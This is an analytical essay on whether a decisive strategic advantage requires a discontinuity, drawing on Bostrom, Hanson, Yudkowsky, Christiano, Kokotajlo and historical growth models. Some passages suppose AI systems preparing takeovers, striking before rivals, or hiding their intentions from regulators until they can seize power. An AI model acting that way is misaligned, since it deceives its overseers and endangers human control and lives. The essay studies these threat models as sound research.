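# Do decisive strategic advantages require a discontinuity? Evidence from military technology and industrial power

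## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what counts as a discontinuity?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could be a state, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) system acting on its own behalf. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could happen if machines surpassed human thinking in nearly every field. Most later writing about decisive strategic advantages also concerns AI.

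Bostrom linked a decisive strategic advantage to speed. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project might finish before the next one had properly begun. Many later writers came to assume that only a sudden jump in capability could put anyone so far ahead. Others reply that the rifle and the steam-powered factory improved step by step and still gave their owners overwhelming power. Whether dominance requires a jump is a separate question from whether a jump is enough to produce dominance. The answers to both depend heavily on what "dominance" and "jump" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

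### An ability, whether or not anyone uses it

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the holder. This definition describes an ability, so in *Superintelligence 7*, her 2014 notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace asks separately whether a project will gain the advantage and whether it will use it to form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reads the term the same way in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to attempt domination, or might try and fail through bad luck.

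In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's working definition is the unilateral ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. To show why will matters, he imagines a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a few people with immunity. A terrorist group might accept that outcome, but a democratic government never would, so he denies that the weapon gives the government a decisive advantage.

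Including a state's willingness to use its advantage in the definition has some merit, especially for a government trying to guess what a rival will do, but it muddles historical comparison. A state with crushing superiority that left its neighbours alone would not count as having a decisive strategic advantage, and the case would look like a failure of the technology. For example, Pimpale recounts that in the early Cold War senior US officers argued for a preventive attack while the Soviet Union still lacked the means to answer in kind, and that Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. Bostrom's usage separates the question of whether such an attack would have worked from whether any president would have ordered it.

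His sentence also doesn't say how long the advantage must last, though some newer definitions do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term for an actor's ability to get the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely, and adds that it is "not at all clear" that this will be possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also makes a durable lead part of the concept. Requiring durability may change little for an AI that could rule the world, since it could presumably stop challengers from arising. The requirement matters a lot for historical cases, because an overwhelming lead that lasted four years could count as a decisive strategic advantage only under a definition without it.

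Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage also depends on the state of the world at the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today.

### Weaker kinds of power

Conquest of a single region is probably the most common stand-in for a decisive strategic advantage over the world. In the discussion under Grace's notes, one reader offers the example of the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men conquered a large empire, and this happened twice. Other readers object that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of this success. Even setting those objections aside, Spain dominated the Aztecs and the Incas but not its rivals in Europe. Grace asks when anyone has held such an advantage "at a smaller scale than the world", and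 these cases are sensible evidence for that question as long as we remember the difference in scale.

Coercive leverage is the power to make others give way without ruling them. Pimpale's example is a nuclear arsenal, since threatening to use it can be enough to make an opponent back down. Nuclear states have had this leverage for decades, yet other countries still regularly refuse their demands. Some current definitions of a decisive strategic advantage fall between leverage and domination. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as unrivalled dominance in which competitors are "greatly militarily outmatched". But an outmatched country with a few surviving missiles can still refuse to give way. According to the stricter EA Forum entry, domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, and may require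 that no existing or future attack could unseat the holder.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. In its simplified model, where growth keeps accelerating, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them, ending with more than 99% of output. Passing the halfway mark only makes this possible, because the country or bloc would still have to bear the cost of cutting off trade and keep its technology from leaking. Forethought also sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. By its figures, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. They do not dominate the world, partly because an alliance is not one actor and partly because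 the remaining countries include nuclear powers.

Half of output may not be necessary either. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review treats it as an upper bound, because an actor with that much could probably win by plain military force, and a cleverer strategy might require far less.

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala sets the lowest threshold. His *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) introduces the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. He wanted a term for an AI that attacks before it is able to take control. Suppose two AI systems are each preparing a takeover. Waiting improves each system's plan but also raises the chance that the other moves first, so each may have reason to act even if it is unlikely to succeed,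 and a failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions. Sotala also notes that someone of ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. If so, several governments have long had a major strategic advantage without having a decisive one.

### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of capability that is worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. This definition follows the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group measures a jump by how many years earlier the advance arrived than the old trend would have produced it. Ten to a hundred years is a "moderate" discontinuity, and a hundred or more is a "large" one. A discontinuity is also "robust" if the old trend was clear enough that the new point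 plainly breaks with it, which is a matter of judgement.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity by dividing the progress since the last data point by the past rate of progress, then subtracting the number of years that passed.

In an invented example, the longest-ranged gun in the world reaches 250 metres in 1700 and 1,000 metres in 1760, an average gain of 12.5 metres a year. In 1764 someone builds a gun that reaches 1,300 metres. The extra 300 metres would have taken 24 years at the old rate but took four, so the new gun is a 20-year discontinuity.

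If the same history is treated as exponential growth, range doubled every 30 years, since it quadrupled in 60. At that pace, a rise from 1,000 to 1,300 metres takes a little over 11 years, so the same gun is only about seven years early and falls below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. AI Impacts found that the choice of trend also matters in real data on warships. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class shows eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 against the usual linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic curve (one that steepens faster than any exponential).

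The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton per worker per day, but doubts that it was a large discontinuity in cost. So a claim that an invention was a discontinuity is incomplete without the quantity and the trend.

A technology that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once does not count as discontinuous, because AI Impacts' method subtracts the century of delay from the century's worth of progress. The pace of progress can also change with little or no jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single linear trend across all records. It does find four modest discontinuities when it splits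 the history into several trends.

The size of a discontinuity in years of progress does not measure how much better the new technology is. If a technology improves by 0.1% a year, a hundred-year jump is a gain of about 10%, which is unlikely to win a war. A technology that doubles every year, by contrast, improves eightfold in three years without any discontinuity. AI Impacts found ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century, among cases it had picked because they looked abrupt, but the size of those jumps in years does not by itself show which of them gave anyone an advantage.

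### Speed, smoothness and concentration

Writers on AI tend to discuss this as "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The word combines three properties that can vary separately: how fast progress is, how smooth it is, and how much of it is concentrated in one actor.

Bostrom classed takeoffs by length, with a fast one lasting minutes to days. According to AI Impacts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This is partly a test of smoothness, because the result depends on whether moderately fast growth came before very fast growth. "Slow" thus came to mean "smooth" for many people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects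 to this usage because a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. CeSIA's *1.6 Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, more clearly lists speed and continuity as separate factors.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates the problem with a toy economy. AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays fixed at 1, while AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so the economy grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years. That is just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires, so this takeoff does not count as "slow", even though AI output grew smoothly throughout.

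Concentration is also separate from discontinuity. Grace notes that all the copies of some AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without anyone holding a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society might control the copies. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way. A design that everybody downloads on the same morning could be a very large jump but barely shift the balance between rivals. Progress can also be slow and concentrated. A country that grows one percentage point a year faster than its neighbours never pulls ahead suddenly, but after a century its output relative to theirs is about 2.7 times what it was.

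### Two ways of stating a lead

A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. If two laboratories follow the same path three years apart and capability doubles every three years, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every year, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. For a constant doubling time, the ratio is 2^(time lead / doubling time).

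People who argue about AI often state a lead in time but draw a conclusion that depends on the gap in capability. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. IAPS argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good.

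The gap between two rivals can grow even when the leader's time lead stays constant. Kokotajlo, while correcting his earlier case for dominance through gradual progress, compares two rivals to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind.

Ratios have their own weakness, because they need a scale on which "twice as much" means something. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which doubts that racing would produce a decisive lead, gives the example of one side at "capability level" 30 and its competitors at 15. Whether the first side is twice as good at anything that would decide a conflict depends on what the levels measure.

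### Sorting the cases

Any historical case in which somebody gained a new capability can go into one of four boxes.

| | Dominance | No dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | | |
| No jump | | |

One solid case of dominance without a jump would refute the claim that dominance requires a jump, and one solid case of a jump without dominance would refute the claim that a jump is sufficient. A jump followed by dominance fits both claims but proves neither, since the winner might have won anyway and other jumps may not have led to dominance. A case with neither also fits both claims, but it helps answer the more modest question of whether jumps make dominance more likely, which requires comparing how often dominance occurs with and without a jump. Cases collected because they looked abrupt would badly overrepresent jumps.

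Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes vastly superhuman within a short time, is sufficient for rapidly gaining a decisive advantage but not necessary for it. If a hard takeoff counts as a jump, he should expect the top right box of the table to stay empty for jumps of that size, while the bottom left box may contain cases.

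Taken literally, Bostrom's definition would leave the "dominance" column blank, because nobody has ever dominated the entire world and it is hard to prove that anyone could have. Historical cases qualify only under a looser standard, which counts dominance over an actor's particular rivals in the region where it faced them.

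## Why might a sudden jump be needed?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how far the leading AI project is ahead of the next one with how long a takeoff lasts. He expects serious competitors to be a few months to a few years apart, as they were in earlier technology races. If the gap is six months and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival starts. If the takeoff lasts two years, the leader is a quarter of the way through when the rival starts, and if it lasts twenty years, only a fortieth. In a takeoff that slow, several projects could advance together without any of them getting far ahead.

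In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks a takeoff of days, months or a few years is more likely than one of decades, so he takes the prospect of a single winner seriously. He argues that even a lead of months could give the first superintelligent system enough time to deal with its rivals and form a singleton.

This argument requires a fast takeoff, which a smooth curve can provide if it is steep enough. It also doesn't show that the leader has to finish the takeoff alone. If a half-finished takeoff already let the leader shut down its competitors, the takeoff could last longer than the gap and still produce one winner. To conclude from Bostrom's comparison that dominance requires a jump, we must also assume that no project can get decisively ahead of rivals who are improving at the same time.

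### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about "foom", a burst of self-improvement that would leave one AI far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and he thought the resulting system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Hanson mostly disputed that the increase would be local.

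Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

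Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback, since the team's better tools did little to help it build the next ones faster. He and Hanson therefore roughly agree about why the team didn't take over the world, but disagree about whether an AI would be in the same position.

Hanson's broader evidence comes from economic history. In *Outside View of Singularity*, from June 2008, he counts perhaps four occasions on which a much faster kind of growth began: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Those who adopted the new kind of growth early did gain on the others, but by less each time. He suggests three causes:

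- Fewer generations now fit into the time that the economy takes to double, so a head start of a given fraction of a doubling contains fewer generations in which to displace anyone.
- Information spreads more easily. When lineages couldn't share an insight, it could spread mainly by its holders replacing everybody else.
- Economies depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

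From this Hanson expects only moderate inequality in the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

He admits that the point about generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and an AI that copies itself in minutes could reverse it. The other two causes seem stronger, but they rest on a few very different events. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether extending such a trend is a valid inference. It compares this with predicting what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, where we would reason from the energy released and the economics of losing the region. The British example is also less reassuring than it seems. No country won alone, but a group of neighbouring states pulled away from most of the world, so power was hardly evenly distributed.

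Hanson expects economic growth to speed up abruptly. His IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity* presents history as a series of abrupt transitions that came with almost no warning. He thought the next one would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month, instead of about every fifteen years. At the weekly rate, eight weeks would bring as much growth as 120 years at the old rate. He nevertheless disputes the claim that a jump is sufficient for dominance. He expects no single winner, partly because even a spectacular gain in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only slightly.

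Hanson does think jumps matter for small teams. During the debate he listed fifteen factors, including some Yudkowsky added, that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One, "lumpy design", is about jumps. Quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Most of the rest concern concentration, including how unequal the competitors' resources are, whether past wins help them win again, how much information leaks, and whether they need inputs from each other. Another is how sensitive demand is to quality, because if all buyers choose the slightly better product, a small lead is enough.

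In later writing, Hanson argues that very lumpy advances, advances that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. A technology with all three properties, he argues, is rarer still. A tiny team would probably need such a technology to overtake the world. A large actor could do so with a less lumpy advance, since it starts with more of the other advantages.

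### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues for a gradual takeoff. He reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as big an impact. Economic growth should therefore pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. In the alternative he describes, earlier systems matter very little compared with the "real" one, and whoever builds that one gets a decisive strategic advantage. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

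Many people have concluded from this kind of gradualism that no single project could dominate. Kokotajlo paraphrases their argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019): there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions will form against it. In full, the argument has four premises.

1. Before anyone builds a given AI system, someone builds a slightly worse one.
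2. The slightly worse system already has most of the better one's economic and military effect.
3. Rivals of the leader hold systems of that slightly worse kind.
4. Rivals with slightly worse systems can stop the leader from dominating them.

History mostly supports the premise that progress is smooth, with a worse version of a technology coming before a better one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds a low base rate of large discontinuities in technology (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). It excludes inventions that raise a measure above zero for the first time, which happens at least once for every measure that starts at zero. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule.

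The premise about effects is also about smoothness, but it concerns how useful a technology is rather than how advanced it is. A technology can improve steadily while its usefulness stays near zero for years and then rises sharply.

Even if AI progress is smooth, one project could own both the best system and the slightly worse one that came before it. The most obvious owner of last year's version is the project that built this year's. Christiano argues that if somebody can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because that AI would have made enormous profits in the meantime. This is a good reason to think that the earlier system would exist and make money, but the money could all go to one firm.

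The last premise depends on how much superiority it takes to win. It also depends on whether "slightly" refers to time or capability, because the same lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when progress is fast.

### Out-innovating the rest of the world

Kokotajlo's essay also records an objection he had often heard, that it is very implausible for one project to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. A superintelligence dropped into today's world might do so, but in a gradual takeoff the rest of the world would also have advanced AI and would, in total, be improving faster than any one project. On this view, one project could pull ahead of everyone only if it were already producing more innovations than all the others combined before the explosive phase began.

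Part of the argument is arithmetic. A project that starts with fewer innovations than everyone else combined and ends with more must at some point have produced them faster than everyone else combined. Without a jump, its share of the world's innovation also has to rise through 10%, 20% and 40% before it reaches half. But the share could pass half during the explosive phase rather than before it, if the leader's growth speeds up more than everyone else's.

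A larger difficulty is the word "combined". Take an invented field of ten projects, in which the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and each of the other nine makes 10, with no two projects discovering the same thing. The nine together outpace the leader by 90 to 12. After five years the position depends on who shares with whom:

| Arrangement | Leader can use | Each rival can use |
|---|---:|---:|
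| Nobody shares | 60 | 50 |
| The nine pool their work and shut the leader out | 60 | 450 |
| Everybody publishes | 510 | 510 |

The rates of discovery are the same in every row, and no project makes a jump. The objection is strongest when the other nine projects act as one, in which case the leader loses badly. When they don't, the leader has more discoveries than any one of them, although it makes less than an eighth of the total. Its lead of 60 to 50 may be far from decisive, but having more than the rest combined is not the right test of that. Kokotajlo's own reply is that a project can draw on what others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, but Christiano doubts that a project that refused to trade could keep up.

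So the objection is mostly a claim about concentration. It assumes that innovations flow freely among the leader's rivals, or that the rivals would form an effective coalition. Either assumption could be true or false whether progress is smooth or abrupt. In this argument, smooth progress only rules out a small project suddenly overtaking everyone from far behind.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In his September 2021 reply to *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky grants that precursors nearly always exist but denies that they have a proportionate effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. An almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by only about an hour.

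Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 times it grows to about 22,000 times its original size. Christiano had written that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that "before" might mean five days, while Christiano's argument needs something like five years.

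He also thinks the effects of weaker systems may never show up in the economy. Regulators can keep a useful but imperfect AI off the market for years, while an AI that intends to seize power won't ask for their approval. If that AI can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it strikes.

Yudkowsky cites chimpanzees and humans as evidence that intelligence in particular behaves this way. The two are close relatives, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large unused ability. AI developers will be working on usefulness all along, so they should leave fewer such gains to be found. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges that Christiano showed the comparison shouldn't carry much weight. The comparison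 is also weak evidence about who ends up dominant, because humans overtook chimpanzees as a species, in many competing groups that all had the same kind of brain. Even a real jump in ability left no single human group in charge.

The reply seriously weakens the premise that a slightly worse system has most of the effect, but it doesn't support the claim that dominance requires a jump in technology. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the AI's intelligence grows without any discontinuity. If power can rise abruptly while technology improves smoothly, then whoever is ahead at the right moment might become dominant without a technological jump.

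The claim that a decisive strategic advantage requires a discontinuity is worth testing only if the discontinuity is in something other than power, such as the range of a gun or the output of a factory. An actor either has a decisive strategic advantage or doesn't, so if the jump were measured in power, every case of dominance would begin with one and the claim would be true by definition.

Bostrom's comparison still applies if the threshold is sharp. A rival six months behind crosses the same threshold six months later, unless the leader has used the time to stop it. The threshold also may not be a fixed level of ability. *contra collier on iabied*, part of a 2025 exchange on whether AI could take over, contains the objection that no particular IQ makes a system capable of world domination, because much depends on how people and other AI systems respond. An ability that would overwhelm an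 unprepared opponent might fail against one with an AI almost as good.

### Companies and major powers

Christiano had discussed dominance directly two years before that exchange with Yudkowsky, in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay. Kokotajlo had suggested that a project with more computing power than its competitors might keep pulling ahead. Christiano answered that if computing power were really so important by then, having more than all the competitors combined would require a large fraction of the world's spending. An actor of that size would be a "coalition of states" rather than a project. He argued that a project could get there while remaining small only if the market had badly underpriced the project's inputs.

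Another reader of the essay made a similar point about starting size. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it has to double about 17 times relative to everyone else to match them. A country that produces a quarter of world output only has to triple relative to the rest. The "rest of the world combined" objection is therefore much weaker when applied to a large state than to a company, and weaker still if some other states are its allies.

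Christiano agreed about states. He thought one great power could plausibly build up a technological lead and eventually defeat its rivals easily in a war, and he expected this to take less and less time if growth accelerated. He did not make this depend on a sudden jump. He still doubted that a company could do the same by keeping its technology to itself. An easy victory in war falls short of complete world domination, especially if the losing side has nuclear weapons, but it could not happen if smooth progress always kept rivals nearly equal.

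## How can steady progress open an overwhelming gap?

Christiano accepted that a great power could pull far ahead of its nearest rival without a sudden jump, if enough progress happens in the years that separate them. Both could follow the same smooth curve, with the rival reaching each point a few years later. For a given lag, a steeper curve gives the leader a larger lead in capability.

### A constant delay

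If the leader is L years ahead and capability doubles every D years, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower, because its capability has doubled L/D times since it was at the follower's current level.

If capability doubles every 10 years, a leader with a 30-year lead is three doublings ahead of its rival and 8 times as capable. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a lead one-tenth as long gives the same advantage, so a 3-year lead is enough when capability doubles every year. A thousandfold advantage takes a lead of about ten doubling times.

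The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same over time as long as the doubling time and the delay don't change. If the leader goes from 8 units to 16 while the follower goes from 1 to 2, the gap widens from 7 units to 14, but the leader is still eight times as capable. So exponential growth alone doesn't turn a modest lead into a dominant one. The ratio rises only if the follower falls further behind in years or growth speeds up.

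*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines how a speed-up in growth affects rich and poor countries. It gives the example of Britain, where income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

The essay then models a future in which poor countries put AI to productive use ten years after rich ones, and a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The formula for a constant delay gives a similar result, since ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income by about 5.2.

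Rearranging the model's formula gives the delay. Suppose machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in one country as in another, and the cost of using machines halves every three years. The cost must halve about 3.3 times to fall tenfold, so the country where machines are relatively more expensive automates a given task about ten years later.

A constant delay is a strong assumption. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that many poor countries never completed earlier technological revolutions, so their curves were lower as well as later. Coefficient Giving accepts that he is probably right, which would make the gap larger than the formula predicts.

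The gap can also shrink again. The ratio between leader and follower stays at its new level as long as growth at the frontier stays high. If the leader slows, the follower keeps growing quickly for a while, and the ratio falls back. An advantage that comes only from fast growth therefore lasts about as long as that growth plus the follower's delay, unless the leader uses the advantage to change something.

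### When growth keeps speeding up

In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest case is a capability proportional to 1/(time remaining), where the time remaining is the time left before the date at which the formula would give infinity. Capability doubles each time the remaining time halves. If growth starts ten years before that date, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half years, and the third fifteen months.

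If the leader has a time τ left, a follower L years behind has τ + L left. The ratio of their capabilities is (τ + L)/τ, or 1 + L/τ. For a time lead of one year:

| Time the leader has left | Capability ratio |
|---|---:|
| 10 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 11 |
| 0.01 year (under four days) | 101 |

In the first row the leader is only 10% more capable than the follower. Less than ten years later it is 11 times as capable, although the follower has moved along the same curve and fallen no further behind in time. The curve has no jumps. Someone who fitted an exponential to the early years would record a discontinuity near the end, as with the Royal Navy's warships, but only because they had chosen the wrong trend. Forethought's model of a country or bloc outgrowing the world assumes growth of this kind.

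Real growth levels off before it reaches infinity, so the ratio between leader and follower depends on how close to the end date the acceleration continues. If growth levels off when the leader has a year left, a one-year lead never makes the leader more than twice as capable as the follower. For the leader to become 11 times as capable, the acceleration has to continue until five weeks before the end date. The advantage is also brief. If the leader's capability levels off at that point, the follower reaches the same level a year later.

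Both formulas take the time lead as given. They show that smooth progress is compatible with an enormous gap, but they don't explain why a follower would stay a year behind while progress becomes ten or a hundred times as fast.

### Kokotajlo's argument of 2019

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which AI Impacts republished in September 2019, Kokotajlo tried to supply the missing steps. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project or system could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

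He first claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He asks the reader to imagine all of 1939 Germany transported to 1910. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and he thinks a single ship of the new type could have beaten all the old ones together. Planes built 30 years after their opponents would be limited only by the ammunition they could carry.

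No state has ever been 30 years ahead of the entire rest of the world, so this claim rests on imagined wars, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken western Europe first and used the industry there. The reader doubted that the industry of 1910 could have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality. The exchange makes the claim look less certain than the ship example, because a lead in weapons is of limited use without a matching supply system.

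The second claim is that faster progress shortens the lead needed. If a 30-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, then a 3-year lead should be enough at 10 times that pace, and a 0.3-year lead at 100 times. This follows from the same relation between L and D, since dividing both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

The third claim is that leads of this length occur and can last. Kokotajlo thought a one-year gap between the best project and the second best was normal in technology, especially for the rare projects with massive funding. He gave two reasons why such a gap might survive:

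- Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he expected them to increase only slightly while research became 10 to 100 times as fast. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own.
- Investors and parent companies already supported AI companies through years of losses, so a project wouldn't have to sell its discoveries straight away. His example was the AI company DeepMind, which in 2019 had, by his account, never made a profit.

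He also argues that no country gained a decisive advantage in the Industrial Revolution because, although Britain tried to keep its technology at home, spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. He thinks it is much harder to stop technology from leaking out of a whole economy than out of a single company.

In Kokotajlo's illustrative story, the leading AI companies stop publishing. The front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo says those six months are equivalent to 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, but his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years. His argument needs a lead of about 30 years, which six months would match only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

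### The model of hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a project doesn't have to out-innovate the whole world. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use its own secrets plus everything that anyone has published.

Suppose the public pool contains 1,000 ideas, the leader has hoarded another 100 and its rival has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010. If the rest of the world then publishes 1,000 more, the totals become 2,100 and 2,010, and the leader is still 90 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo added that a project's rate of discovery should rise with the number of ideas it can use. The leader would then hoard new ideas faster than its rival, and the gap would widen.

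The model leaves out money. Christiano doubted that a project could keep up without trading because it would forgo the income it needs to buy equipment and other people's inventions. Kokotajlo came to find this argument persuasive in the case of an economic boom. If the economy doubles every year and a project's budget stays the same, after three years the budget buys an eighth of its former share of the world's resources. Backers who were rich enough at the start may by then be poor compared with other funders of research.

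There may be ways to keep the hoard secret while income keeps pace with the economy. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the proceeds on one secretive project, whose budget would then grow as fast as everything else. Only a state could do this, which fits Christiano's view that a major power is a more plausible candidate for dominance than a company.

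### The mistake in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew part of his earlier argument because it had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the rival has 10. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to close the gap of 90. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 a year and needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas.

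When progress that everyone shares speeds up, leads measured in time shrink automatically. Kokotajlo earlier observed that leads of up to three years are fairly common today and assumed that one could last through the takeoff. He now thinks that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

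His two cars on a motorway ramp stay three seconds apart because each accelerates under its own power. Published discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If that wind supplied 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance between the cars would still grow a little, but the second car would reach any given point much less than three seconds after the first.

In a numerical example, two rivals start three years apart and capability doubles every ten years, so the leader is only 1.23 times as capable as its rival. Progress then becomes ten times as fast.

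| Situation | Doubling time | Time lead | Capability ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the speed-up | 10 years | 3 years | 1.23 |
| After it, if each rival's own past progress drives its growth | 1 year | 3 years | 8 |
| After it, if common progress drives everyone's growth | 1 year | 0.3 years | 1.23 |

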